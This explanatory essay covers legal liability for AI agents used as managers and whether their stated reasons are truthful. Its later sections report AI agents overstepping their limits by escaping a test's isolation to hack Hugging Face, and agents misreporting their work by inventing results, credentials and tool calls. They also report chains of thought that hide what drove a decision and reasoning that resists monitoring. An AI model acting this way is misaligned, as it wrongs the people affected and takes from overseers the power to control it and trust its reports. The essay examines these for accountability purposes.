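For accidents and many other civil wrongs, the main rule is vicarious liability. An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. So the bakery owner must compensate the cyclist whom her well-trained driver knocked down. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, controls how employees do it and can insure against the cost.

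A company can also be at fault itself. British and Canadian courts traditionally look for a "directing mind", someone senior enough that their fault counts as the company's. The idea goes back to *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum*, a 1915 House of Lords decision about a fire on a ship.

These rules fit software badly, partly because the word "agent" has two meanings. In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf with that person's consent. Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that existing law generally reserves this role, and the role of an employee whose wrongs make an employer vicariously liable, for humans and legal entities. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in law. American law can treat a computer program as an instrument through which somebody acts, like a telephone or a van.

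A firm can reduce its liability for careless mistakes by replacing a human manager with an AI agent. Suppose the manager of Marek's depot tells staff to stack parcels too high beside the public counter, and a stack falls on a customer. The manager was careless, so the firm must compensate the customer, however well it chose and trained her. Now suppose an AI agent drew up the stacking plan. Software has no legal duty of care to breach, so the firm cannot be vicariously liable for the agent's mistake. The customer must instead show that the firm itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent.

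Petrin thinks real gaps of this kind are possible but probably rare, because people can generally trace the harm to a failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. He is probably right that in most cases someone was careless. But the customer has to prove it, and the firm and its supplier hold the evidence. If the manager had been human, the customer would only have had to prove that the stacking was careless.

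### Contracts and false statements

Courts have readily held companies to contracts made by their software. In a 2007 English case, insurers let a program automatically quote prices and issue policies to brokers. The judge held that an insurer was bound by a policy even while it did not know the policy existed, because it had invited brokers to use the program. He compared the program to an automatic ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by keeping it ready to take money.

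The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) relied on this case in *Quoine v B2C2*, where it addressed the harder question of what happens when an automatic contract rests on a mistake. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency by algorithm, and its programmer had set the software to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each if other offers on an exchange nearly disappeared. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange, Quoine, caused this, and Quoine's system bought ether from B2C2 for other customers at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

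Quoine argued that the trades were not binding because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 exploited. This defence depends on what the other party knew, but no human at either end knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at whether the programmer knew or ought to have known, when he wrote the program, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. It found that he had not, and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

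The court also took into account anything the programmer, or whoever ran the program, learned before the contract was made. This is a useful rule for AI managers because a firm that discovers its agent is exploiting confused applicants, and leaves it running, cannot plead ignorance about the contracts the agent makes later.

However, the judges limited their test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* contrasts these with machine-learning systems, whose output can vary for the same input. B2C2's programmer chose the price of 10 bitcoin, but nobody chose the terms that an agent like Luna offers a particular applicant. The engineers who trained the underlying model work for another company and don't know about the shop. A court could look instead at whoever wrote the agent's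 instructions, but that person may have told the agent only to make a profit for the shop.

The dissenting judge in *Quoine*, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human review that the parties had never agreed to. His test is artificial, but it may turn out to be the better one for AI agents because it does not depend on how the software works.

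Holding a company liable for an AI agent's false statement is harder than holding it to a contract the agent made, because the claimant usually has to show carelessness. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

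Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

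The decision is famous but has little legal weight. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case from written evidence. In a message to fellow scholars of private law titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Most interestingly, the tribunal found carelessness easily. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not identify any person who had made an error. If higher courts take the same approach, a company will in practice have to prove that it took care with its software, which would make the claimant's case much easier.

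Courts may not go that far. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements that ChatGPT had made about a radio host. According to Petrin, courts have declined to hold developers liable merely for releasing a system that can make errors, and have considered the developers' warnings and the care they took. But an employer would find it difficult to rely on warnings. If Marek asks the app whether reporting an injury will count against him and the answer is no, the firm would struggle to argue that he should have known not to trust the app that manages him.

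### Discrimination

A court can often hold an employer liable for discrimination without identifying who made the decision. In American law, a practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as necessary for the job. Unlike intentional discrimination, disparate impact doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. If an employer uses software that rejects far more applicants over 40 than under 40 without a good reason, it may be liable even if no person knew about the disparity.

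In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Workday replied that it only supplies software, and that anti-discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies.

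Judge Rita Lin rejected part of this defence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She found that Workday was not an employment agency, since it did not find workers for its customers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting applicants. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a function to software from delegating it to a person. The agent in this case is Workday, a legal person, so the ruling does not treat the software itself as an agent.

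At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it to employers without telling them. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers could not be accused of intentional discrimination unless they knew. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be, and companies could escape responsibility by handing decisions to AI.

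Her solution works because the vendor in the example knows what its tool does. Suppose instead that the tool had learned from old hiring records to avoid these graduates, and nobody at any company had noticed. Treating the vendor as an agent would not help, because the vendor would have no discriminatory intent either. Only a disparate-impact claim would remain, as in Mobley's own case. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact.

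The plaintiffs have won most of the rulings since then:

- In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She thought that whether the system disadvantaged them was a question for common evidence, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.
- In March 2026 she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, as Workday pointed out, according to HR Dive (2026).
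- In June 2026 she held that under Californian law a vendor is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so its liability need not depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that she dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add it.
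- In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the March ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The next dispute is whether the applicants can sue as a group. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains the plaintiffs' argument that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so one answer would apply to everyone. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the case involves three features from two developers, that each customer switches on and configures these features for itself, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, because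 it sees no evidence that its AI ever scored most of them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, some applicants may be blaming AI for ordinary rejections, which could seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case. But individual stories are not enough to settle the matter either way. That would require comparing how older and younger applicants fared after the software had scored them, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages.

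Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, notes that Air Canada blamed the system and Workday blames the humans, and regards both as ways to avoid accountability. That is a little unfair to Workday. If recruiters did read every application and reach their own view, the software would not have rejected anyone, and Workday would have a good defence. But Lee, Lee and Mutlu's interviews suggest that what is formally only a recommendation can decide the outcome in practice, so a court would need to know how often recruiters departed from the scores.

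In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop enforcing civil rights law through disparate impact claims, the kind best suited to cases involving AI. Private plaintiffs can still bring such claims, but they have to find out that an algorithm was involved and pay for statisticians.

### Carelessness and defective products

When an AI manager causes physical harm, the victim can ask whether the deployer, the developer or both were careless. The developer designs and tests the system and warns users of its limits. The deployer decides what to use it for, connects it to its own data and monitors it. If the agent that planned the parcel stacks had never received the height limit for the counter, the depot's owner would probably be at fault. If the agent had received the limit but did not follow it, the developer might be at fault, unless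 the owner had seen the agent fail to follow limits before.

Courts can divide the blame between the person using an AI system and the company behind it. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), which concerned a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, a Florida jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver and one third on the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), also in Florida, parents alleged that a chatbot had led their child to suicide. Petrin's *Corporate Accountability for AI* reports that the court found the companies behind the chatbot had created a foreseeable risk by releasing it, and so owed a duty to take precautions. The case settled before any court decided whether they had breached that duty. Petrin concludes from such cases that courts focus on what the organisation did rather than on whether the AI misbehaved.

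Employers also have a duty to provide a safe system of work, which does not depend on finding a careless manager. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1937), a mining company argued that it was not responsible for an unsafe system because it had left the system to a qualified manager, as the law required. The House of Lords held that the duty stays with the employer, whoever carries it out. The same argument should fail for a firm that leaves its rotas to an AI agent. If the rotas gave drivers too little time to sleep and one of them crashed, that driver could sue the firm for failing to provide a safe system, without showing which human was to blame.

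The European Union has also changed the rules for developers. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the 1985 directive that it replaces covered software at all. Under the new directive, the victim must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that anyone was careless. Several provisions deal with the difficulties that AI creates:

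- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, provided this is at least likely.
- In judging whether a product is defective, the court considers its ability to keep learning after its release.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from updates, or from a lack of security updates, while the software is under its control.
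- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability.

This is a large improvement for someone injured by an AI-controlled warehouse robot, but it offers little to most workers with a grievance against an AI manager. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or wages lost through unfair dismissal. An employer that only uses the software is not its manufacturer, so claims against the employer still depend mostly on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make carelessness easier to prove in such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

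Claims based on carelessness are hardest to make when everybody took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm that nobody could have foreseen. Vicarious liability would cover the same harm if a human employee had carelessly caused it. Diamantis (2023), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes extending vicarious liability to software. He would treat an algorithm like an employee of any company that has substantial control over it and expects to benefit substantially from it. Under this test, Marek's firm would be responsible for its agent even if another company had built the agent.

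Petrin is sceptical because a court would have to decide whether the software had committed a wrong, and whether it had done so within the scope of its job. This seems manageable for simple carelessness, because a court doesn't need to know what went on inside the software to decide whether a reasonable manager would have stacked the parcels so high. Petrin would rather ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care. This avoids treating software like an employee, but if the standard is only reasonable care, an enterprise that met it would not have to pay the customer.

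### Offences that need knowledge or intent

Some laws apply only if the wrongdoer knew something or acted for a particular reason. An employer may lawfully dismiss a courier for lateness but not for complaining about safety. Fraud requires dishonesty, and many crimes require intent. Petrin names these cases as one of two narrow gaps in existing law, the other being harm that nobody could foresee.

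When the cost-cutting agent dismissed Marek because of his injury report, no human meant to punish him, and the people who gave the agent its goal did not know about him. If a depot manager had dismissed him for the same reason, a court could infer her motive from her emails or testimony. Marek should win if the law prohibits any dismissal that results from an injury report, but he may well lose if it requires proof that somebody meant to punish him.

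Courts can already combine what several people know and treat it as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Perhaps no single employee knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report them, but the jury was allowed to add together what different employees knew. But this only combines knowledge that people have, so an injury report that sits unread in a database would not count.

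Marek has a better argument where the law requires only that he notify the firm. A letter that reaches a company's office normally counts as notice even if nobody opens it. A report through the firm's own app should count too, because the firm chose how couriers must report injuries and should not benefit from leaving those reports unread. This would establish that the firm knew about the injury, but not that it intended to punish him for it.

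In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from New Zealand, held that whose knowledge counts as a company's depends on the purpose of the statute being applied. A company had failed to disclose a large shareholding that its investment managers had bought without the board's knowledge. The disclosure rule would be easy to evade if only the board's knowledge counted, so the court attributed the managers' knowledge to the company. A court could use the same reasoning to attribute the information an AI manager has on file to the company, at least where the statute would otherwise protect nobody, although this would be a considerable step because the investment managers were people.

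Diamantis would take that step. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he draws on a philosophical theory that a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his memory if he relies on it as others rely on their brains. On this view, a company that relies on an algorithm to store information and make decisions should treat the algorithm as part of its own mind. The firm would then know about Marek's injury because its system held that information.

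The argument is convincing for stored information, which a court can check, but less so for intent. An agent's records may show that the injury report influenced its decision without showing that it aimed to punish Marek. The agent's own explanation may be no better as evidence, since it could have produced it after the decision. A more modest reform would shift the burden of proof, so that courts would not need to decide whether software has intentions. In European discrimination cases, once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. If Marek could show that the agent had his injury report and dismissed him the same night, the firm could likewise have to prove that the report played no part.

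Some newer offences were meant to let prosecutors convict a company without finding a guilty director, but they still depend on some human being guilty. Under an offence in force in the United Kingdom since September 2025, a large organisation is liable if an associated person, such as an employee or agent, commits fraud for its benefit and it did not have reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. If an AI agent misleads customers but no person behind it was dishonest, then apparently no associated person has committed fraud and the offence does not apply.

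Putting a human back into the process does not always solve the problem. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a manager wanted to get rid of a whistleblower and invented complaints about her performance. A colleague believed the complaints and dismissed her in good faith. The UK Supreme Court held that the manager's hidden reason was the real reason for the dismissal. If an AI agent gave an honest supervisor a misleading reason to dismiss Marek, the injustice would be much the same. But the court's rule refers to a person above the employee, and judges would have to decide whether software can count as one.

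### An attack that no human chose

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them isolated. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

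METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its independent findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test scored them rather than stealing the answers.

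Air Canada had effectively blamed its chatbot as if it were an outsider, whereas OpenAI identified the agents as its own, moved to contain them and paused part of its training for two weeks. But a company can accept that its system did something without accepting that it owes compensation.

Negligence looks like Hugging Face's best claim. The kind of harm was plainly foreseeable, even though OpenAI could hardly have predicted the particular target, because testers isolate agents during a hacking test to keep them from hacking someone. Hugging Face would still have to show that the isolation fell below a reasonable standard, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

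A charge of hacking would be much weaker. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access without authorisation. Nothing in these findings suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the company apparently did not learn that they had until a week after the attack. If OpenAI's staff had noticed on the first day and let the agents continue, the reasoning in *Quoine* would support the charge.

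METR's findings also show how Diamantis's proposals would work in practice. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents were trying to do from their messages, so there is evidence of something like purpose. Purpose also matters for vicarious liability, because an employee who breaks into a building to do better at her assigned task is closer to acting in the course of her work than one who breaks in to rob it. But 700 agents took part, perhaps with different information and aims, so a court would again face the problem of many hands when deciding whose purpose counted.

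In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation of several AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the breach cannot have prompted it. Neither step settled whether OpenAI is liable for what its agents did. A lawsuit by Hugging Face would be the most direct way to find out, but Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, and it has a commercial reason to avoid suing OpenAI, which buys many of its chips from Nvidia.

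### Which claims reach the company

The table sets out how each kind of claim would fare if an AI agent acted and no human made the particular decision.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Does it reach a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company put the software to work making such agreements | Yes, though a dispute about a mistake may depend on what people knew |
| False statement | The company was careless and the claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Often, unless the company took care or gave a clear warning |
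| Disparate impact | The system puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason | Yes for the employer; the vendor's liability is still in dispute |
| Employer's duty of safety | The system of work was not reasonably safe | Yes, whoever or whatever designed it |
| Negligence towards others | The deployer or developer failed to take reasonable care | Only with proof of carelessness |
| EU product liability | A defect caused injury or damage to private property or data | Yes for the developer, but not for lost wages |
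| Vicarious liability | An employee or someone in a similar position committed a wrong | No, if only software acted |
| Intentional wrongs and crimes | Someone had the required knowledge or intent | Usually not |

So Marek could probably hold the firm to a promise its app made him, and he could sue over a dangerous rota. If the agent dismissed disabled couriers more often than others, he might have a discrimination claim even without knowing why it chose him. His weakest claim would be the one he probably cares about most, that the firm dismissed him because he reported an injury.

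Legislators could close much of this gap without making AI a legal person. They could hold an employer responsible for what its management software does, as if a human manager had done the same thing with the same information. The firm could still defend a dismissal on its merits, but it could no longer win just because no person had made the decision. The rule would also remove the legal advantage firms now gain by automating a manager's job. It would not guarantee that the company has the money to pay.

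## Whether an AI manager can give a true account of its decisions

Marek's weakest claim, that the firm dismissed him because he reported an injury, depends on why the agent acted. He could ask the agent, and it would answer within seconds and in as much detail as he liked, but its account would be useful to him or to a court only if it were true.

An AI manager can provide a record of its actions, such as which files it opened and when it ended a worker's contract, and it can state reasons for its decision. Neither establishes what caused the decision inside the software. Nobody can read those causes directly, so people have to infer them from tests. For example, the record might show that the AI manager opened Marek's injury report at 1:56 and ended his contract at 2:00, while the reason it gave was that his on-time rate was too low. The rate, the injury report or both could have caused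 the decision, and the record and the stated reason are not enough to tell which.

The record of an AI manager's decisions can be much better than a human manager's. A human manager who dismisses a courier rarely notes every file she looked at, and she may misremember at a hearing a year later. Software can log every file opened, message sent and payment made as it happens, at almost no cost.

Stated reasons are less reliable, because a language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits what came before. A sensible reason for a dismissal fits well whether or not it influenced the decision. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the decision can depend on what the model has already written. But other things can influence the decision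 without appearing in the text.

Sometimes the mismatch is harmless. If Marek had been stealing parcels, the theft might justify his dismissal even if the agent had dismissed him for another reason. But where the law forbids dismissing someone for a particular reason, a respectable reason that played no part in the decision can hide the unlawful one.

### Invented work at HurumoAI

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which AI agents held every post except his own, to see whether they could run a company. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he describes agents phoning him unprompted to report work they had never done. He estimated that about 10 per cent of what they told him was made up.

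*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives examples of AI agents making things up. Ash, the chief technology officer, reported in detail that performance on mobile phones was up 40 per cent, although nobody had done any development work. Kyle, the co-chief executive, invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. An agent's inventions stayed in its memory, and it later recalled them as fact.

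This makes false reports harder to catch. If an auditor asked Ash about the 40 per cent a week later, Ash would probably give the same figure. That consistency would show only that Ash had stored a figure it had made up, although we normally treat consistency as a sign that a witness is telling the truth.

The agents also managed a human intern, Julia, and often forgot which tasks they had given her. Megan, the head of sales and marketing, dismissed her by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there. Rock-Torcivia reported this in May 2026, three months before Andon Labs announced a dismissal that was supposedly the first of its kind. If Julia had asked Megan why she was dismissed, she might well have received another made-up explanation.

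HurumoAI was material for a podcast, and the 10 per cent figure is one man's impression of five agents on one software platform. Newer agents may invent less. The agents produced a working prototype within three months when Ratliff gave them a highly structured environment. But the failure matters for any firm that lets an agent write its own record. Ash's claim would have been easy to disprove from the app's code history, which does not depend on Ash's reports. A record is trustworthy only if it comes from the systems the agent acts on, such as the payroll or the email server, and not from the agent's own summary.

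### How often stated reasons leave out the real influence

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without seeing inside the model. They change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the change they made.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, acknowledged hints that changed their answers. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints suggested what the user believed, while others came from sources such as hidden data about the question. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In those cases, the rate at which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models, and training methods predicted the rate better than model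 size did.

Across the models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints about what the user believed. The leading question that Andon Labs' staff asked Luna was a hint of this kind. If Luna's model resembled those in the study, its stated reasons for the dismissal could easily have left out the question that prompted them.

Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it, but the gap may instead arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, Marek would receive a letter with the final answer, while the firm kept the chain of thought, if it kept it at all.

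The percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also come from multiple-choice questions with planted hints, a task very different from managing people.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions closer to those of a manager, about job interviews, loans and university places. A language model proposed features that might affect the decisions and, for each feature, wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that feature. The researchers looked for features that significantly changed a tested model's decisions but that the model cited in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

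The hiring test used 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Changing only names, pronouns or similar details shifted the share of applicants who got an interview by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women, although their output did not state this preference, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans.

An AI's false account of its decision can be convincing. When the researchers changed one sentence about a loan applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision. In one version it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, and in the other it found that good credit outweighed the same debts. It never cited religion as a reason. A reviewer would have to compare the two explanations to notice the problem, because either one would be satisfactory on its own.

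The hiring test covered only software engineering, the rewritten applications may have differed in unintended ways, and a third of the detected effects had confidence intervals that included zero. The method can also miss explanations that misstate how much a factor mattered, because it counts a factor as mentioned even if the model calls it irrelevant, as Grok 4.1 Fast often did with applicants' backgrounds.

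There is also evidence that stated reasoning can be accurate. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that such reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and other research finding that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent that plans shifts for forty people probably has to write down intermediate steps, so its reasoning may be a good guide to how it built the rota. Deciding whether to dismiss one person takes much less working out, so the reasoning may be least reliable for some of the decisions that matter most to workers.

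The chain of thought may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI added that this finding came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely to break safety and security restrictions overall. An AI manager built on such a model might wrong fewer workers, but those it did wrong might find it harder to prove. Fortune reported that several safety experts worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might extend Astra's design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

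### Human managers rationalise too

People also give false reasons, often without knowing it. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that position had affected their choice. A manager who prefers applicants like herself may sincerely believe that she chose them for their experience.

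If we rejected AI managers merely because their stated reasons may be false, we would have to reject human managers too, because theirs may be false as well. Neither Young nor Arcuschin and colleagues gave their tasks to human managers, so their results cannot show that models' explanations are less truthful than people's.

The comparison is weaker when someone has to investigate a particular decision. A lawyer can question a human manager for hours, compare her answers with her emails and ask her colleagues what she told them at the time. This works partly because she was there and remembers something of what she thought. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that once the session of an agent that produces software ends, there is no colleague left to ask. A lawyer could still question the same model, but, like Luna, it could rely only on saved records. It might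 answer differently the next day, or agree with the lawyer because of how he phrased the question.

A human manager also has a stake in being believed, because she may lose her job or face prosecution if a tribunal catches her lying. Ratliff remarked that a company would normally ease out an employee who made things up, whereas all of his agents did it and he got used to it. But a personal stake can also motivate lying, as when the manager in the *Jhuti* case invented complaints to get rid of a whistleblower. An AI agent has neither that motive nor the fear of exposure that keeps many people honest.

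If a firm has kept everything an AI agent started from, investigators can rerun Marek's case hundreds of times without the injury report. They cannot do this with a human manager, who would still remember Marek and the report. Rerunning decisions could make up for much of what is lost without cross-examination, but only if the firm lets someone independent use its records.

### What the record must contain

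Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, asked people responsible for governing AI in companies what they needed to know about their AI agents. They interviewed 10 specialists and surveyed 370 executives. Nearly all the specialists wanted to start with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are active. One said this was necessary because some companies have thousands of agents that nobody monitors.

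The specialists also wanted to see an agent's reasoning and use of tools, which they often considered more important than a plain log of inputs and outputs. They wanted to know the context of each decision, including the agent's permissions at the time. Agents often inherit the access rights of the person who created them. If someone in human resources set up Marek's agent, it might be able to read injury reports because that person can.

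In the survey, 76.1 per cent of executives rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2 per cent said the same of safeguards that automatically block an agent when it breaks company policy. Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits if executives find such tools critical. The specialists interviewed may also have misunderstood what traces show. They valued traces because they "show the reasoning steps the agent took to reach a decision", but the experiments on stated reasons give us grounds to doubt this.

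A record is still worth having if people treat the reasoning in it as a claim to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. If Marek's agent had considered a warning and rejected it as too expensive, a record of that would be valuable evidence.

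Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a standard format for such records but have not yet reported its use in practice. Each record must name an accountable owner. Naming the model and any human reviewers is optional, but a record of a dismissal should include both. A digital signature would reveal whether anyone had altered a record, but they acknowledge that it cannot show that the record was true or complete, or stop someone from deleting it. The firm also cannot assume that every entry is real, because reviewers of the Hugging Face attack found faked tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The firm should therefore store the record where the agent cannot write to it.

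For Marek's dismissal by the cost-cutting agent, a usable record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | On-time rate of 88 per cent; injury report from 18:40; past files of injured couriers, opened at 1:56 | Whether the agent had seen the injury report |
| Version | Exact versions of the model and the agent software, with the agent's saved notes | Whether investigators can run the same system again |
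| Instructions | Keep deliveries on time at the lowest cost; no rule about health information | Whether anyone had told the agent to ignore injuries |
| Permissions | Read all courier files; end contracts without approval | Who gave the agent this power, and when |
| Action | Ended the contract at 2:00 and sent a notice | Whether it considered a warning first |
| Stated reason | On-time rate below 90 per cent | Whether couriers with similar rates kept their contracts |
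| Outcome | The account system confirmed the lock at 2:01; Marek found out at 7:00 | Whether the action really took effect |
| Human review | None before the contract ended | Who could have stopped it |
| Owner | Anna Nowak, head of courier operations | Who must answer for the decision |

The outcome needs its own entry because an agent may report an action that never happened, as Ash did, or forget one that happened, as Megan did. The owner must be someone with real power over the agent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly warns that an organisation chart is not enough for human oversight, and says an employer should be able to show who reviews the system, what they may decide and when they must step in.

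Firms that divide a decision among several agents need to join the agents' records. One agent might score couriers, another look for savings and a third end contracts. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then contains the whole decision. An investigator who saw only the third agent's log might conclude that it had simply followed a score.

### Testing the reason the agent gave

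The record shows that the agent read the injury report four minutes before it ended Marek's contract. This is suspicious, but it does not prove that the report made the difference. The firm could find out by running the decision again with one fact changed at a time. Suppose it ran each version 100 times and got these invented results:

| Version of the case | Runs in which the agent ended the contract |
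|---|---|
| Exactly as recorded | 84 |
| Without the injury report | 9 |
| With the injury report, but an on-time rate of 95 per cent | 79 |

Removing the injury report would save Marek's job in most runs, while improving his on-time rate would hardly help him. The agent's stated reason would therefore be misleading, even though his rate was below 90 per cent. *Position* (2026) describes a check much like the one in the last row, in which researchers change whatever the model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies.

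These tests measure how much the injury report raised the chance of dismissal. They cannot establish what the agent would have done that particular night without it, and they do not identify which of the agent's steps was responsible. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how difficult it is to identify the step, using an artificial chain of four steps. The first and third are coin tosses with no effect on the outcome. The second retrieves a piece of information, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth acts on it, copying the value nine times in ten and reversing it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth values:

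outcome = ½ × information + ½ × action

Suppose both values were 1, so the outcome was 1. An investigator can measure a step's influence by repeating it at random many times, rerunning the later steps each time, and comparing the average outcome with the original. If she repeats the retrieval, the average falls to ½. Repeating the first coin toss also reruns the retrieval, so the average again falls to ½. This method therefore makes the irrelevant toss seem as important as the retrieved information that decided the outcome.

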